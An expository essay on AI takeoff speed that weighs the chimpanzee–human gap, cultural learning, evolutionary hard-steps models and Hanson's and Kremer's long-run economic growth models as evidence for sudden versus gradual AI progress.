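In a more precise version of the argument, Christiano says that the prior probability of his explanation sets an upper limit on how much anyone should learn from the gap about the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky quotes this version in the transcript of their 2021 discussion.

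Suppose the ordinary view is that intelligence improves like any other technology, and the rival view is that it is unusually prone to leaps. Let p be the probability that someone who holds the ordinary view would give to Christiano's explanation before hearing about chimpanzees. If the explanation is correct, we should expect a large gap. The probability of the gap on the ordinary view is therefore at least p, since other causes can only add to it. On the rival view, that probability is at most 1, so the gap favours the rival view by a factor of at most 1/p.

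Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this factor. Someone who gives the rival view a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. If p is 0.5, the factor is at most 2, so the odds rise to at most 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. The table shows the highest probability that the gap could justify for other starting probabilities.

| Belief in the rival view beforehand | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.1 |
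|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 20% | 24% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 56% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

The limit is correct, but how strict it is depends on p. Yudkowsky replies that theories devised to explain away the few known awkward facts often don't deserve a high prior probability. If p is 0.1, someone can reasonably go from thinking the rival view unlikely to thinking it probable.

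The calculation also assumes that Christiano's explanation, if true, would make the gap certain, which seems too generous. A measure that nobody optimised could jump, but it could also stay flat or rise slowly. If the explanation would produce a gap this large only 40% of the time, p has to be multiplied by 0.4. With p at 0.5, the limit on the factor then rises from 2 to 5, and the 20% belief can go as high as 56%. The Bayesian argument is therefore a good reason not to treat the gap as decisive, but it shows that the gap is weak evidence only to someone who already thinks the explanation is likely to be true and likely to produce a gap this large.

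### Small changes that open many domains

Yudkowsky's main reply in 2021 was that Christiano had explained the timing of the gap but missed what it implies about minds. Natural selection favoured hominids who could chip hand axes, make water pouches and outwit each other. The resulting brains could also handle nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, although no ancestor had needed to do so. People had to add methods of thinking along the way, but these required no new brain structures, so they spread far faster than genes could.

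Selection also adds few genes, and adds them slowly. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small addition to a design that works well for a chimpanzee's problems can produce one that copes with a vastly wider range of problems. This would be a fact about which minds are possible, so it would hold whatever selection had been favouring at the time, and would also apply to minds that engineers build.

Yudkowsky also uses the gap between chimpanzees and humans to argue against the idea that an almost-finished technology should have almost the same impact as the finished one. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the impact. Other primates do not drive cars, even with ten times the human accident rate, or build spaceships that get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. When Christiano wrote that somebody could always train a slightly worse AI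 before a really powerful one, Yudkowsky answered that evolution also produced *Homo erectus* before humans. Nobody has measured either percentage, and both depend heavily on what one counts, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the first be large and the second small.

Yudkowsky concedes part of Christiano's argument. Because neither humans nor chimpanzees were selected for general usefulness, he agrees that the path should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it. He gave two AI systems of that period as examples: MuZero, which learned many Atari games, and the language model GPT-3. He thought both were less intelligent than a chimpanzee but, in a shallow way, more general than an animal at a similar stage would be. However, he rejects the step from "the circumstances are different" to "progress will therefore be smooth". He calls this an argument from ignorance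 because it replaces the one input-output curve we have seen with one that nobody has seen.

Christiano and Yudkowsky come closest to agreeing about what Christiano calls universality, the ability to learn more or less anything given enough time. Christiano argues that if universality is so valuable, developers will accept higher costs and lower speed to get it early, so the first AI to have it would be weaker than a human. Yudkowsky finds this very plausible but doubts that the weak stage would last long, since the developers could give the same system a hundred times more computing power. Such a system could also have abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code or exact arithmetic. They then disagree about how long the weak version would exist before someone scaled it up. Comparing chimpanzees with humans can't settle that, because no one could enlarge a hominid's brain the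 way developers can add computing power to an AI.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a LessWrong post responding to Christiano's essay, reaches a milder version of Yudkowsky's conclusion by treating evolution as a search across a landscape. Each point is a possible animal, and its height is how well that animal does on some measure. Evolution moves in small steps, because children differ only slightly from their parents, so if it gains height suddenly, the ground there must be steep. The post adds that a search aimed directly at intelligence would look for the steepest slopes and might find more of them than a search aimed at something else. It also expresses doubt that AI developers really aim at intelligence, since they usually optimise narrow stand-ins, such as a score in a game. It concludes that evolution is small but positive evidence for sudden jumps.

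A reader defended Christiano in the comments, arguing that if evolution did not select for general intelligence until late in its history, only the last part of the path is evidence about the landscape. Progress there could have been continuous, just fast on an evolutionary timescale. Fossil skulls support this argument. Brain size tripled over about 120,000 generations, which is about a thousandth of one percent per generation, with no sudden jump. Ability might have risen less evenly than size, but a change that looks sudden in the fossil record can still contain more small steps than any AI project is likely to take.

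### What toddlers can do that apes can't

Experiments suggest that the gap is more specific, at least early in life, than the difference in general intelligence that both sides have so far taken it to be. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests involved keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or working out which tool would reach some food. The social tests included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

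| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tests, even though children of that age already have much larger brains. On the social tests, they scored about twice as high as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which says that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people and use those skills to acquire much of their remaining ability. On this account, an adult can do algebra because she inherited a brain that is good at learning from people who already know it, rather than a brain for algebra.

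The experiment has some weaknesses for this purpose. Human experimenters ran the social tests, so the apes had to read the intentions of another species while the children did not. The children had also had more than two years of human upbringing, and most of the apes were older than the children. Equal scores when the children were two and a half also don't show that a chimpanzee and an untaught adult human would be equal, because some human abilities may mature later. Still, if human brains were better at everything from the start, the children should have outscored the apes on the physical tests too.

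The historical record supports the same conclusion. People who thought in symbols existed for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. For most of that time, they would not have seemed vastly more powerful than other large animals, judging by their effect on the planet. Most of the difference that the chimpanzee argument relies on appeared in the last ten thousand years, and no one has identified a large change in the brain over that period.

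### Why chimpanzees have so little culture

If culture made most of the difference, we need to know why other animals have so little of it. The first of Ngo's two questions for testing Christiano's reply is whether simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, would have made them much better at accumulating culture. By "simple" he means roughly what 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could achieve. If such changes exist, selection had simply not favored them, as Christiano thinks. If none exist, culture is hard to reach until a species is close to human in other ways, and the jump reflects something about minds. Ngo thinks there is about a 50% chance that such changes exist.

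Ngo argues that chimpanzees have a good general understanding of their surroundings and good social skills, but lack language, close imitation and teaching. Parrots can form words but have no simple language of their own. Ngo considers three possible reasons and gives a very rough probability that each is the most important.

Ngo gives a 40% chance that culture is of little use to a species without near-human abilities in other areas. Lewis and Laland found that the value of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f, the expected length of a chain of learners before the skill is lost is 1/(1 − f). Raising f from 90% to 95% lengthens the average chain from 10 learners to 20, and 99% lengthens it to 100. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore turn a species that keeps losing its inventions into one that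 builds on them. Culture may also become more valuable in larger groups. Either mechanism would create a natural threshold, and Ngo takes both to suggest that AI might improve quickly too. But this calculation treats one skill at a time. Some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can keep might still grow gradually.

Ngo gives a weight of 45% to the explanation that best fits Christiano's argument, which is that culture might have been useful all along without selection favouring it directly. The ability to speak is useless without listeners, and listeners risk being lied to. Someone who shares useful knowledge may also get nothing in return. Ngo finds it odd that animals overcame similar obstacles to other kinds of altruism, perhaps by starting among relatives, but not to culture. He still gives this explanation the most weight because he can easily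 imagine people breeding chimpanzees for a few thousand years and getting animals with useful cultural skills.

Ngo gives the remaining 15% to complexity. Human infants learn language easily, and this may rest on other abilities that took a long time to evolve. An AI that had acquired those other abilities might gain an important skill very quickly. Together, the two reasons that favour fast takeoff get 55%, and the one that favours Christiano's view gets 45%. This split only slightly favours fast takeoff, and Ngo says that the numbers are very rough.

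### A gain that happens only once

If language and accumulated knowledge account for the human advantage over chimpanzees, there is a different objection to fast takeoff. A species gains enormously by going from almost no accumulated knowledge to a great deal of it, but it can do so only once. The chimpanzee comparison would therefore give no reason to expect another gain of the same size above the human level. Yudkowsky discussed this problem of "one-time gains" in 2013.

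A participant in a discussion titled *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* said that teaching seems to be more or less a yes-or-no difference between humans and chimpanzees, who do it only a little, and that the difference between humans and future AIs seems less like that. But the participant suspected that this might just be a failure to imagine what AIs could do. A chimpanzee trying to think of possible improvements before humans existed would presumably not have thought of writing.

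Language models also do not have to wait for a culture to form, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. Among early humans, language skills and accumulated knowledge reinforced each other. Knowledge could not accumulate much until people could pass it on, and being good at learning brought little benefit until there was more to learn. For a language model, the store of knowledge is already huge, and it grows only slowly until AIs add to it themselves. This makes an exact repeat of the human jump less likely, though an AI could still suddenly become much better at using that knowledge.

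Supporters of fast takeoff can reply that AIs may have one-time gains of their own. In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined a project that assembles the parts of general intelligence that chimpanzees have, such as perception, memory and a library of concepts, and then adds the ability to reflect on them. The result would be roughly human, but it could become a hundred times larger as soon as somebody added a hundred times as many chips, and it might run some thoughts ten thousand times as fast. It could also read its own code and make copies of itself for experiments. Each of these changes would also happen only once, but there may be several in a row.

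This reply seems right, but the argument no longer depends on chimpanzees. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that at least one small change to a mind once had huge consequences. Whether copying or self-inspection would have similar consequences depends on those abilities themselves, and the effects of language are only weak evidence about them.

### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, gives the most detailed explanation of why the human jump should not recur. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against expecting an AI's abilities to suddenly extend to many new domains at once, which some researchers call the "sharp left turn". His argument is about how animals store what they learn.

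Two processes improve animals' behaviour. Natural selection changes a species' genes over many generations, and each animal's brain learns from experience within its lifetime. Learning is far faster, but it does not change the genes an animal passes on, so nearly all of what the animal learned disappears when it dies, and its young start from almost the same place it did.

A machine learning company that worked like this would train a model for months, delete it, make a tiny change to the settings and train the next one from scratch. Its models would improve very slowly, however much each one learned. If the company then found a way to let each new model learn from the last, progress would suddenly become much faster, even with no improvement in the learning method itself. Pope thinks this happened to humans once they could pass on knowledge well. Brains had already been learning quickly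 within each lifetime, and culture allowed what they learned to accumulate.

AI developers do not work under this restriction. Training changes the model's weights directly, and developers keep the weights, data, code and published research, so later projects can use what was learned in earlier ones. This leaves no large stock of wasted learning to recover. Pope therefore thinks the human jump came from an odd feature of biological evolution and is little evidence about AI.

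His explanation fits the late timing of the human advantage better than an explanation based on brain design alone. It also accounts for the similar scores of toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tests. However, chimpanzees already pass on some behaviour, so the change in humans was one of degree. AI may also lose some of what it learns. A language model can work something out in one conversation, but the next conversation starts without it unless somebody saves the result and supplies it again or trains on it. If developers have so far benefited little from such learning, a reliable way to keep it could bring a noticeable gain. The gain would probably be smaller than the human one, because developers already preserve so much by other means and can see what they are losing.

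Pope rejects human evolution as a reason to expect fast takeoff, but he doesn't claim to have ruled out fast takeoff itself. He thinks AIs could speed up AI research, or deliberately seek out data that give them new abilities, and that either could make progress very fast. Christiano took a related position in 2021. He said the natural expectation is for cultural change to overtake biological evolution when the two are equally fast. He likewise expects AI's contribution to research to pass the human contribution when the two are about equal, not to appear suddenly. Yudkowsky responded by asking when in hominid history intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Nobody in the discussion had an answer, and it is hard to think of a unit that could measure both.

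### What AI developers might overlook

Even if evolution missed something, AI developers could too. Ngo's second question is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs, and he gives this a 30% chance. Christiano's reply works only if the answers to both questions are favourable, which would have a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) if the questions were independent. They are not really independent, because whether people overlook a change depends partly on how hard it is to find. Even a 15% chance would not make fast takeoff 85% likely, since if the reply failed, the chimpanzee argument would only regain whatever strength it had before. Ngo moved only slightly towards fast takeoff.

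One reason he has doubts about developers is that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of early versions. He also suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it would bring chimpanzees huge benefits.

An oversight of this kind could matter more in AI than in other fields, because computing power keeps getting cheaper while the idea is missed. If new ideas mostly replace computing power, growth in computing power smooths out progress between one idea and the next. If ideas instead make computing power more effective, an idea that arrives ten years late will be used on much larger computers and may cause a much larger jump. Ngo thinks AI was closer to the first case when systems relied on knowledge that experts had built in, and has since moved towards the second.

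Developers may also fail to optimise for what they intend. They choose a training method and a score, but training determines the details of the resulting system, which they understand poorly. They might train on whichever difficult tasks are easiest to score and hope that wider abilities follow, much as selection for survival on the savannah also produced the ability to do physics. Ngo calls this "capabilities misspecification". Usefulness would then be a by-product, as it was in human evolution, and under Christiano's rule by-products can improve suddenly.

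Christiano's position has a good defence here, because his argument only requires developers to notice which systems are more useful and build on those. They don't have to be clever or understand their systems. A chimpanzee in a forest, by contrast, gains nothing from being slightly closer to inventing science. Companies learn what customers will pay for within months, so a long period of selection for the wrong thing seems less likely than it was in evolution. People can also make up for what an AI lacks. Poor eyesight can get an animal killed however brilliant its ideas are, but an AI that writes good code and cannot plan a project can work beside someone who plans it. As Ngo notes, this allows unfinished systems to be valuable. It would also spread the economic effect of a missing ability over the years before developers add it.

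That defence works best for abilities that people can supply and customers can notice. It is weaker for an ability that does little until it is nearly complete. Copying a skill is an example, because it achieves little when most copies fail. Somebody would have to keep investing in such an ability before it became useful, or discover it while working on something else.

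## From evolution's difficulties to engineers' difficulties

Even if human-level minds evolved easily from ape-level ones, engineers might find the same advance hard, because they use different methods and materials. Anyone who forecasts AI from the hominid record therefore has to explain how the difficulty of evolving a mind relates to the difficulty of building one. They also have to allow for luck, since nobody would be here to study the record if intelligence had failed to evolve.

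### Engineers have foresight

Yudkowsky thinks that engineers should need less effort than evolution to reach any given level of intelligence, although evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Natural selection depends on random mutations, and even a useful one usually disappears or takes hundreds of generations to spread. He compares this to a car industry in which each 2% improvement to an engine had only a 4% chance of adoption and took a thousand generations to catch on. Selection also cannot plan, whereas an engineer can picture a finished design and work backwards. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times, including inside the molecule ATP synthase, because few of the intermediate forms are useful.

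Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that this step relies on optimism about engineers, which needs support from outside the evolutionary record. Someone who is optimistic enough doesn't need evidence from evolution, because they would expect engineers to be able to build a mind even if minds were extremely difficult to evolve.

Evolution also had enormous resources. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵. Simulating that many for a billion years within a single year, at 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending mainly on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip much of this work, since most selection had nothing to do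 with intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. So evolution made up for poor methods with a vast number of trials. Engineers have better methods, but estimating how much better those methods are for designing minds requires evidence from AI research rather than from fossils.

### Eighty years and then ninety

Yudkowsky supposes that engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. He says he would be astonished if they then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us.

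The rough arithmetic in the table shows why. It starts from the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which, according to Shulman and Bostrom, lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. It uses Yudkowsky's figure of 1.8 million years for the last stretch.

| Stretch | Evolution | Engineers, if always faster by the same factor | Engineers, in the example |
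|---|---|---|---|
| Worm to *Homo erectus* | 558 million years | 80 years | 80 years |
| *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* | 1.8 million years | 3 months | 90 years |

If engineers are always about 7 million times as fast as evolution, they finish the second stretch in three months. In the example, they are only 20,000 times as fast once they pass *Homo erectus*, but they are still faster, so their curve stays below evolution's the whole way. A lower curve limits how long each stretch can take, but it doesn't fix the ratio between the two times. On its own, it would allow the second stretch to take up to 1.8 million years.

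Stronger selection in the later period could close some of the gap between three months and 90 years. Closing all of it would require selection on intelligence to have been about 350 times as strong after *Homo erectus* as before. Fossil skulls show no sign of such an increase, at least in selection for brain size.

Yudkowsky accepts that the example is logically possible but gives two reasons for thinking it improbable. One is that it requires *Homo erectus* to have been hard for evolution and the next step easy, for reasons that do not apply to engineers, and nothing we have observed suggests this. He expects the two curves to differ irregularly somewhere, but thinks any one irregularity specified in advance is unlikely.

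His other reason is that engineers who could build *Homo erectus* could already build a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum, a limbic system and the regions that recognise objects. Humans and chimpanzees share the vast majority of this structure, so he describes human intelligence as the icing on a chimpanzee cake. It would be strange if engineers could build that much of a human brain and then got stuck on the rest.

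This seems to me the stronger reason, but it works only if the AI resembles a brain.

Yudkowsky says as much in a footnote. If a visitor from the future told him that the two stretches had taken equally long, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything like *Homo erectus*, and that their method did not extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do. Chess programs had already matched human players at chess in this way.

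### Abilities in a different order

Language models make that exception look much less unusual. In evolution, movement, vision and social life came long before language, and writing came last. AI developers built language models that could write passable essays and working computer programs before anyone had built a robot that could climb and forage like a monkey. No stage of this progress corresponds to *Homo erectus*, since the same system could be far better than every extinct hominid at algebra and far worse at making a hand axe.

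For systems like these, the comparison between 80 years and 90 has no clear starting point, because whatever they still lack could have evolved at any stage. If a model is missing something that mammals had long before apes existed, the quick passage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* is no evidence of how hard it will be to add. Yudkowsky mentioned a small version of this problem in 2013, when he imagined programs that were far ahead of lizards in some respects but lacked one vital thing that mice can do.

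Takeoff could also start earlier if an AI gained abilities in an unusual order. In another footnote, Yudkowsky considers an AI with roughly the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* but outstanding programming ability. He thought it might be able to improve itself up to the human level. This example looks more relevant to language models than the original one, since programming was among the first things they did well.

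A defender of the cake argument could reply that abilities need not appear in the same order as the machinery underlying them. To predict text well, a model may have had to acquire an equivalent of much of what a chimpanzee's brain does. Researchers could look for that equivalent inside the models, but the hominid record gives no reason to assume it is there.

Developers trained language models on text written by people, so engineers started with the products of minds that evolution had taken a long time to make. Language models therefore also don't show that engineers beat evolution from the same starting point. The engineers' curve is below evolution's, as Yudkowsky expected, but partly because of this text rather than foresight.

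### Observers and luck

The comparison so far assumes that evolution on Earth went more or less as it usually would. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a universe in which human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life and one in which it develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. They call this an observation selection effect. We could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we may learn nothing from its evolution here about how hard it was to evolve.

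Whether it is evidence depends on an unsettled philosophical question, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist. Being in one of the first ten rooms was certain given heads and had a 1% chance given tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels that advantage, so the probability of heads is one half.

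The self-indication assumption, when applied to evolution, overwhelmingly favours the universe in which intelligence is common, because that universe contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The assumption also implies that if we initially give any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us, we should become certain that there are.

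Under self-sampling alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, but other facts are. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours. Observers can exist without bats, so finding echolocation here multiplies the odds of 100% relative to 1% by a hundred. For the same reason, Shulman and Bostrom give weight to clever animals outside our line of descent. Octopuses, crows and elephants separately evolved complex learning and tool use. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving abilities like these from a primitive nervous system therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck.

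Shulman's lecture slides on the subject describe three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may also evolve easily. It may be a very unlikely step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. Or the unlikely step may have come earlier, in an ancestral nervous system that happened to be easy to extend. The absence of other species at our level doesn't settle the matter, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Shulman and Bostrom use timing as evidence about the final step to human-level intelligence.

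### Five locks in five hours

In Yudkowsky's version of an example by Hanson, many people each have five hours to pick five locks, one after another. They work by trial and error, and each lock takes far longer than five hours on average. Almost everyone fails, and we hear only from those who succeed.

If a lock takes 100 hours on average, the chance of opening it in any given minute is about 1 in 6,000, however long someone has been trying. For a person who opens all five, the successes therefore fall roughly at random over the five hours. Five random points divide the time into six pieces that average 50 minutes each, one for every lock and one left over at the end. If the locks take 10 hours on average, about one person in 5,800 succeeds, compared with one in 400 million for the 100-hour locks, but the winners report about 50 minutes per lock in both cases. An easy lock that normally takes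 one minute still takes about a minute. We therefore can't tell from a long delay how hard a lock was, although a very short delay suggests that it was easy.

The physicist Brandon Carter applied this kind of reasoning to Earth in 1983. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear, which is close to the total time Earth can support life. Carter saw no reason for the time evolution needs to be so close to the Sun's lifetime. He proposed that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that on the rare planets where it evolves in time, it tends to appear late. The transitions that make it take so long are called hard steps, each of which is expected to take longer than the time available.

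Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, showed that the hard steps on a lucky planet should have similar durations, as should the time remaining after the last one. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) derives an average gap of T/(n + 1) for n hard steps in a habitable period T. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps one billion habitable years left, so T is about 5.5 billion years. If the remaining time equals the average gap, then 5.5/(n + 1) = 1 and n is 4.5. Watson's (2008) best guess was four, and Carter, who had started with one or two, reconsidered the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

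With five hard steps, the average gap is about 900 million years. The probability that a particular step takes no longer than x is 1 − (1 − x/T)ⁿ. This is about 0.5% for the five million years Yudkowsky allows between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*, and about 4.5% for the 50 million years he allows between mouse-like ancestors and humans. He concludes that the hominid stretch is too short to be a plausible hard step and was about as easy for evolution as it looks.

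Shulman and Bostrom use the same model to draw a weaker conclusion, that at most one hard step has occurred since humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. The difference matters because people who pick all five locks can report their success as soon as the last one opens, so their last success is always recent. The calculation has to use the time they spent working on that lock. If evolution could take the final step only from *Australopithecus*, the wait was at most a few million years and Yudkowsky is right. But if any of several large-brained animals could have taken it, the wait began much earlier, and hominids may just have been the lineage that happened to take it.

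In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) measure the time intelligence took to evolve from the origin of sexual reproduction, at least 1.2 billion years ago. They suggest that language might have required a rare combination of gene variants that were useless on their own, although they note that other researchers think it evolved gradually. The long, fairly gradual growth of hominid brains is better explained by many easy steps than by one accident. But it doesn't rule out an accident in the brain's wiring, for which language is the most obvious candidate.

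### An Earth without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. The most often proposed candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People usually consider these improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that earlier attempts may have died out without trace, or that the first success may have prevented others. Humans, for example, may have driven out other hominids who were becoming just as intelligent.

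Mills and colleagues suggest that intelligence appeared late because Earth's environment took a long time to become suitable for it. People need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. Mills and colleagues offer this explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted that model.

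In a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of these transitions might have waited for oxygen or something similar. He objects that the alternative doesn't explain why they are spread so evenly, or why the typical gap is about as long as the time Earth has left. The match with Earth's remaining time does seem to need an explanation. The even spacing supports his case less, because hard steps produce equal gaps only on average. If five dates were picked at random from 5.5 billion years, the shortest gap would typically be about 150 million years and the longest over two billion. The gaps that Mills and colleagues report differ by only a factor of two or three, which is more regular than we would expect from hard steps.

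If Mills and colleagues are right, the worry about luck mostly goes away, but evolutionary time becomes a worse measure of difficulty, since a lack of oxygen caused some of the delay. This makes little difference to the 80-and-90-year example. Counting from 400 million years ago instead of 560 million raises the expected time for the last stretch from about three months to a little over four.

### What carries over to AI

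A step that was hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky observes that complex cells and multicellular life each took about a billion years to evolve, while engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts. If some part of a mouse's brain proved mysteriously hard to design, engineers could also study mice. Yudkowsky says it would be a warning sign if many different self-improving AIs all got stuck at about the same point below the level of a mouse. That point might be one of evolution's hard steps, and the first AI to get past it might then advance quickly. He had little confidence in this sign, and it is even harder to apply to systems that do not fit on a scale from lizard to mouse to human.

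The hominid evidence therefore applies best to an AI built much like an animal brain. If engineers had a working chimpanzee mind in software, we could reasonably expect a human one fairly soon afterwards, unless the last step was a rare accident that they could not copy from living people. The evidence is much weaker for language models. It still shows that evolution could turn an ape's brain into a human's in a few million years, so no part of that change can require foresight. But we can't infer from it which parts a language model already has, or how long the others will take to add.

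Even if evolution's difficulties matched engineers' difficulties perfectly, most of the takeoff would lie outside the evidence, because evolution's curve ends at the human level. Yudkowsky has to assume that the slope he sees between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* continues above that level.

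## World economic growth over the long run

World economic output is the longest record of what people have achieved since evolving roughly their present brains. Output took about nine hundred years to double in the age of farming, but its latest doubling, from 2000 to 2019, took 19 years. Growth has therefore sped up at least once, and people in the takeoff debate explain this in two ways. Hanson thinks the world has passed through a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Others think growth accelerated more or less continuously, because larger populations have more ideas.

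### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He calls each long period of steady growth a growth mode. The table gives the doubling times from his preferred model and recalculated ratios between them. The last column divides the most recent doubling time, 6.3 years, by each ratio.

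| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Next doubling time if this speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 15 days |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 9 days |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | 16 days |

The last column is the forecast. If the next transition resembles the earlier ones, the world economy will start to double about every one to two weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century, and added that people before the earlier transitions would have found similar forecasts just as fantastic.

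The 6.3-year doubling time is the rate that industrial growth is approaching in Hanson's model, and world output has never grown that fast. Hanson combines an old mode producing x with a new mode producing y using the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). If a is 1, total output is the sum of the two. If a is large, the total is close to whichever is larger, so the switch is sharp. If a is close to zero, the new mode takes over very slowly. The best-fitting value of a is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for industry. On this reading, the industrial revolution was still under way in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years and the doubling time was falling towards 6.3.

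Hanson also tried a plain sum of four modes, which has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, so two of the speed-ups are only about fifteenfold and fourfold. The next doubling time could then be three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. Switching between two nearly equal fits therefore changes the forecast from days to a range that includes years. When Hanson announced his first version in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a range of one month to four years.

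The number of transitions matters even more. The first row of the table combines the growth of the largest animals with the growth of their brains relative to their bodies. It doesn't measure an economy, so the step from brains to hunting compares two different quantities. If speed-ups, counted in doublings, are random draws from a normal distribution, the three draws are 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2, and the usual 95% prediction interval for a fourth gives a new doubling time of between three and a half days and seven weeks. Without the brain figure there are only two draws, and the interval runs from no speed-up to an economy that doubles every hour and a half. Nearly all the precision of the forecast therefore comes from treating animal brains as an earlier stage of the economy.

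In 2008 Hanson gave a simpler version in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with output doubling every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and about every 15 under industry. These are speed-ups of roughly 250-fold and 60-fold. He concluded that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month", but those figures actually imply 22 days (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). Starting from the older figure of 6.3 years gives 9 to 38 days, which is close to the published range, so Hanson may have used that doubling time instead. The corrected forecast is about three times slower, though still extraordinary.

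Hanson is less confident about when the next mode will arrive. By his count, output doubled about nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so the next transition would be overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come around 2075. When he used only data up to 1900, his preferred model gave almost the same final doubling time, 6.4 years, but put the arrival of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020.

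### Growth as a single accelerating curve

The rival account doesn't need separate growth modes. The economist Michael Kremer described its mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a population twice as large should produce about twice as many ideas for everyone. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas in turn. If incomes stay near subsistence, population should grow at a rate proportional to its size. Kremer found support for this in the long population record. He also found that among societies that had no contact with each other, those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change.

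The general equation is

growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is population or output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, as in Kremer's theory. For any B above 0, each doubling takes less time than the last by a factor of 2ᴮ, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Output reaches infinity on a definite date.

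Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the most careful attempt to fit this equation. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a curve to the data and treated deviations from it as errors. Roodman let random shocks affect later growth, so a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy to grow from in the next. Using output since 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distribution the model predicted from earlier observations.

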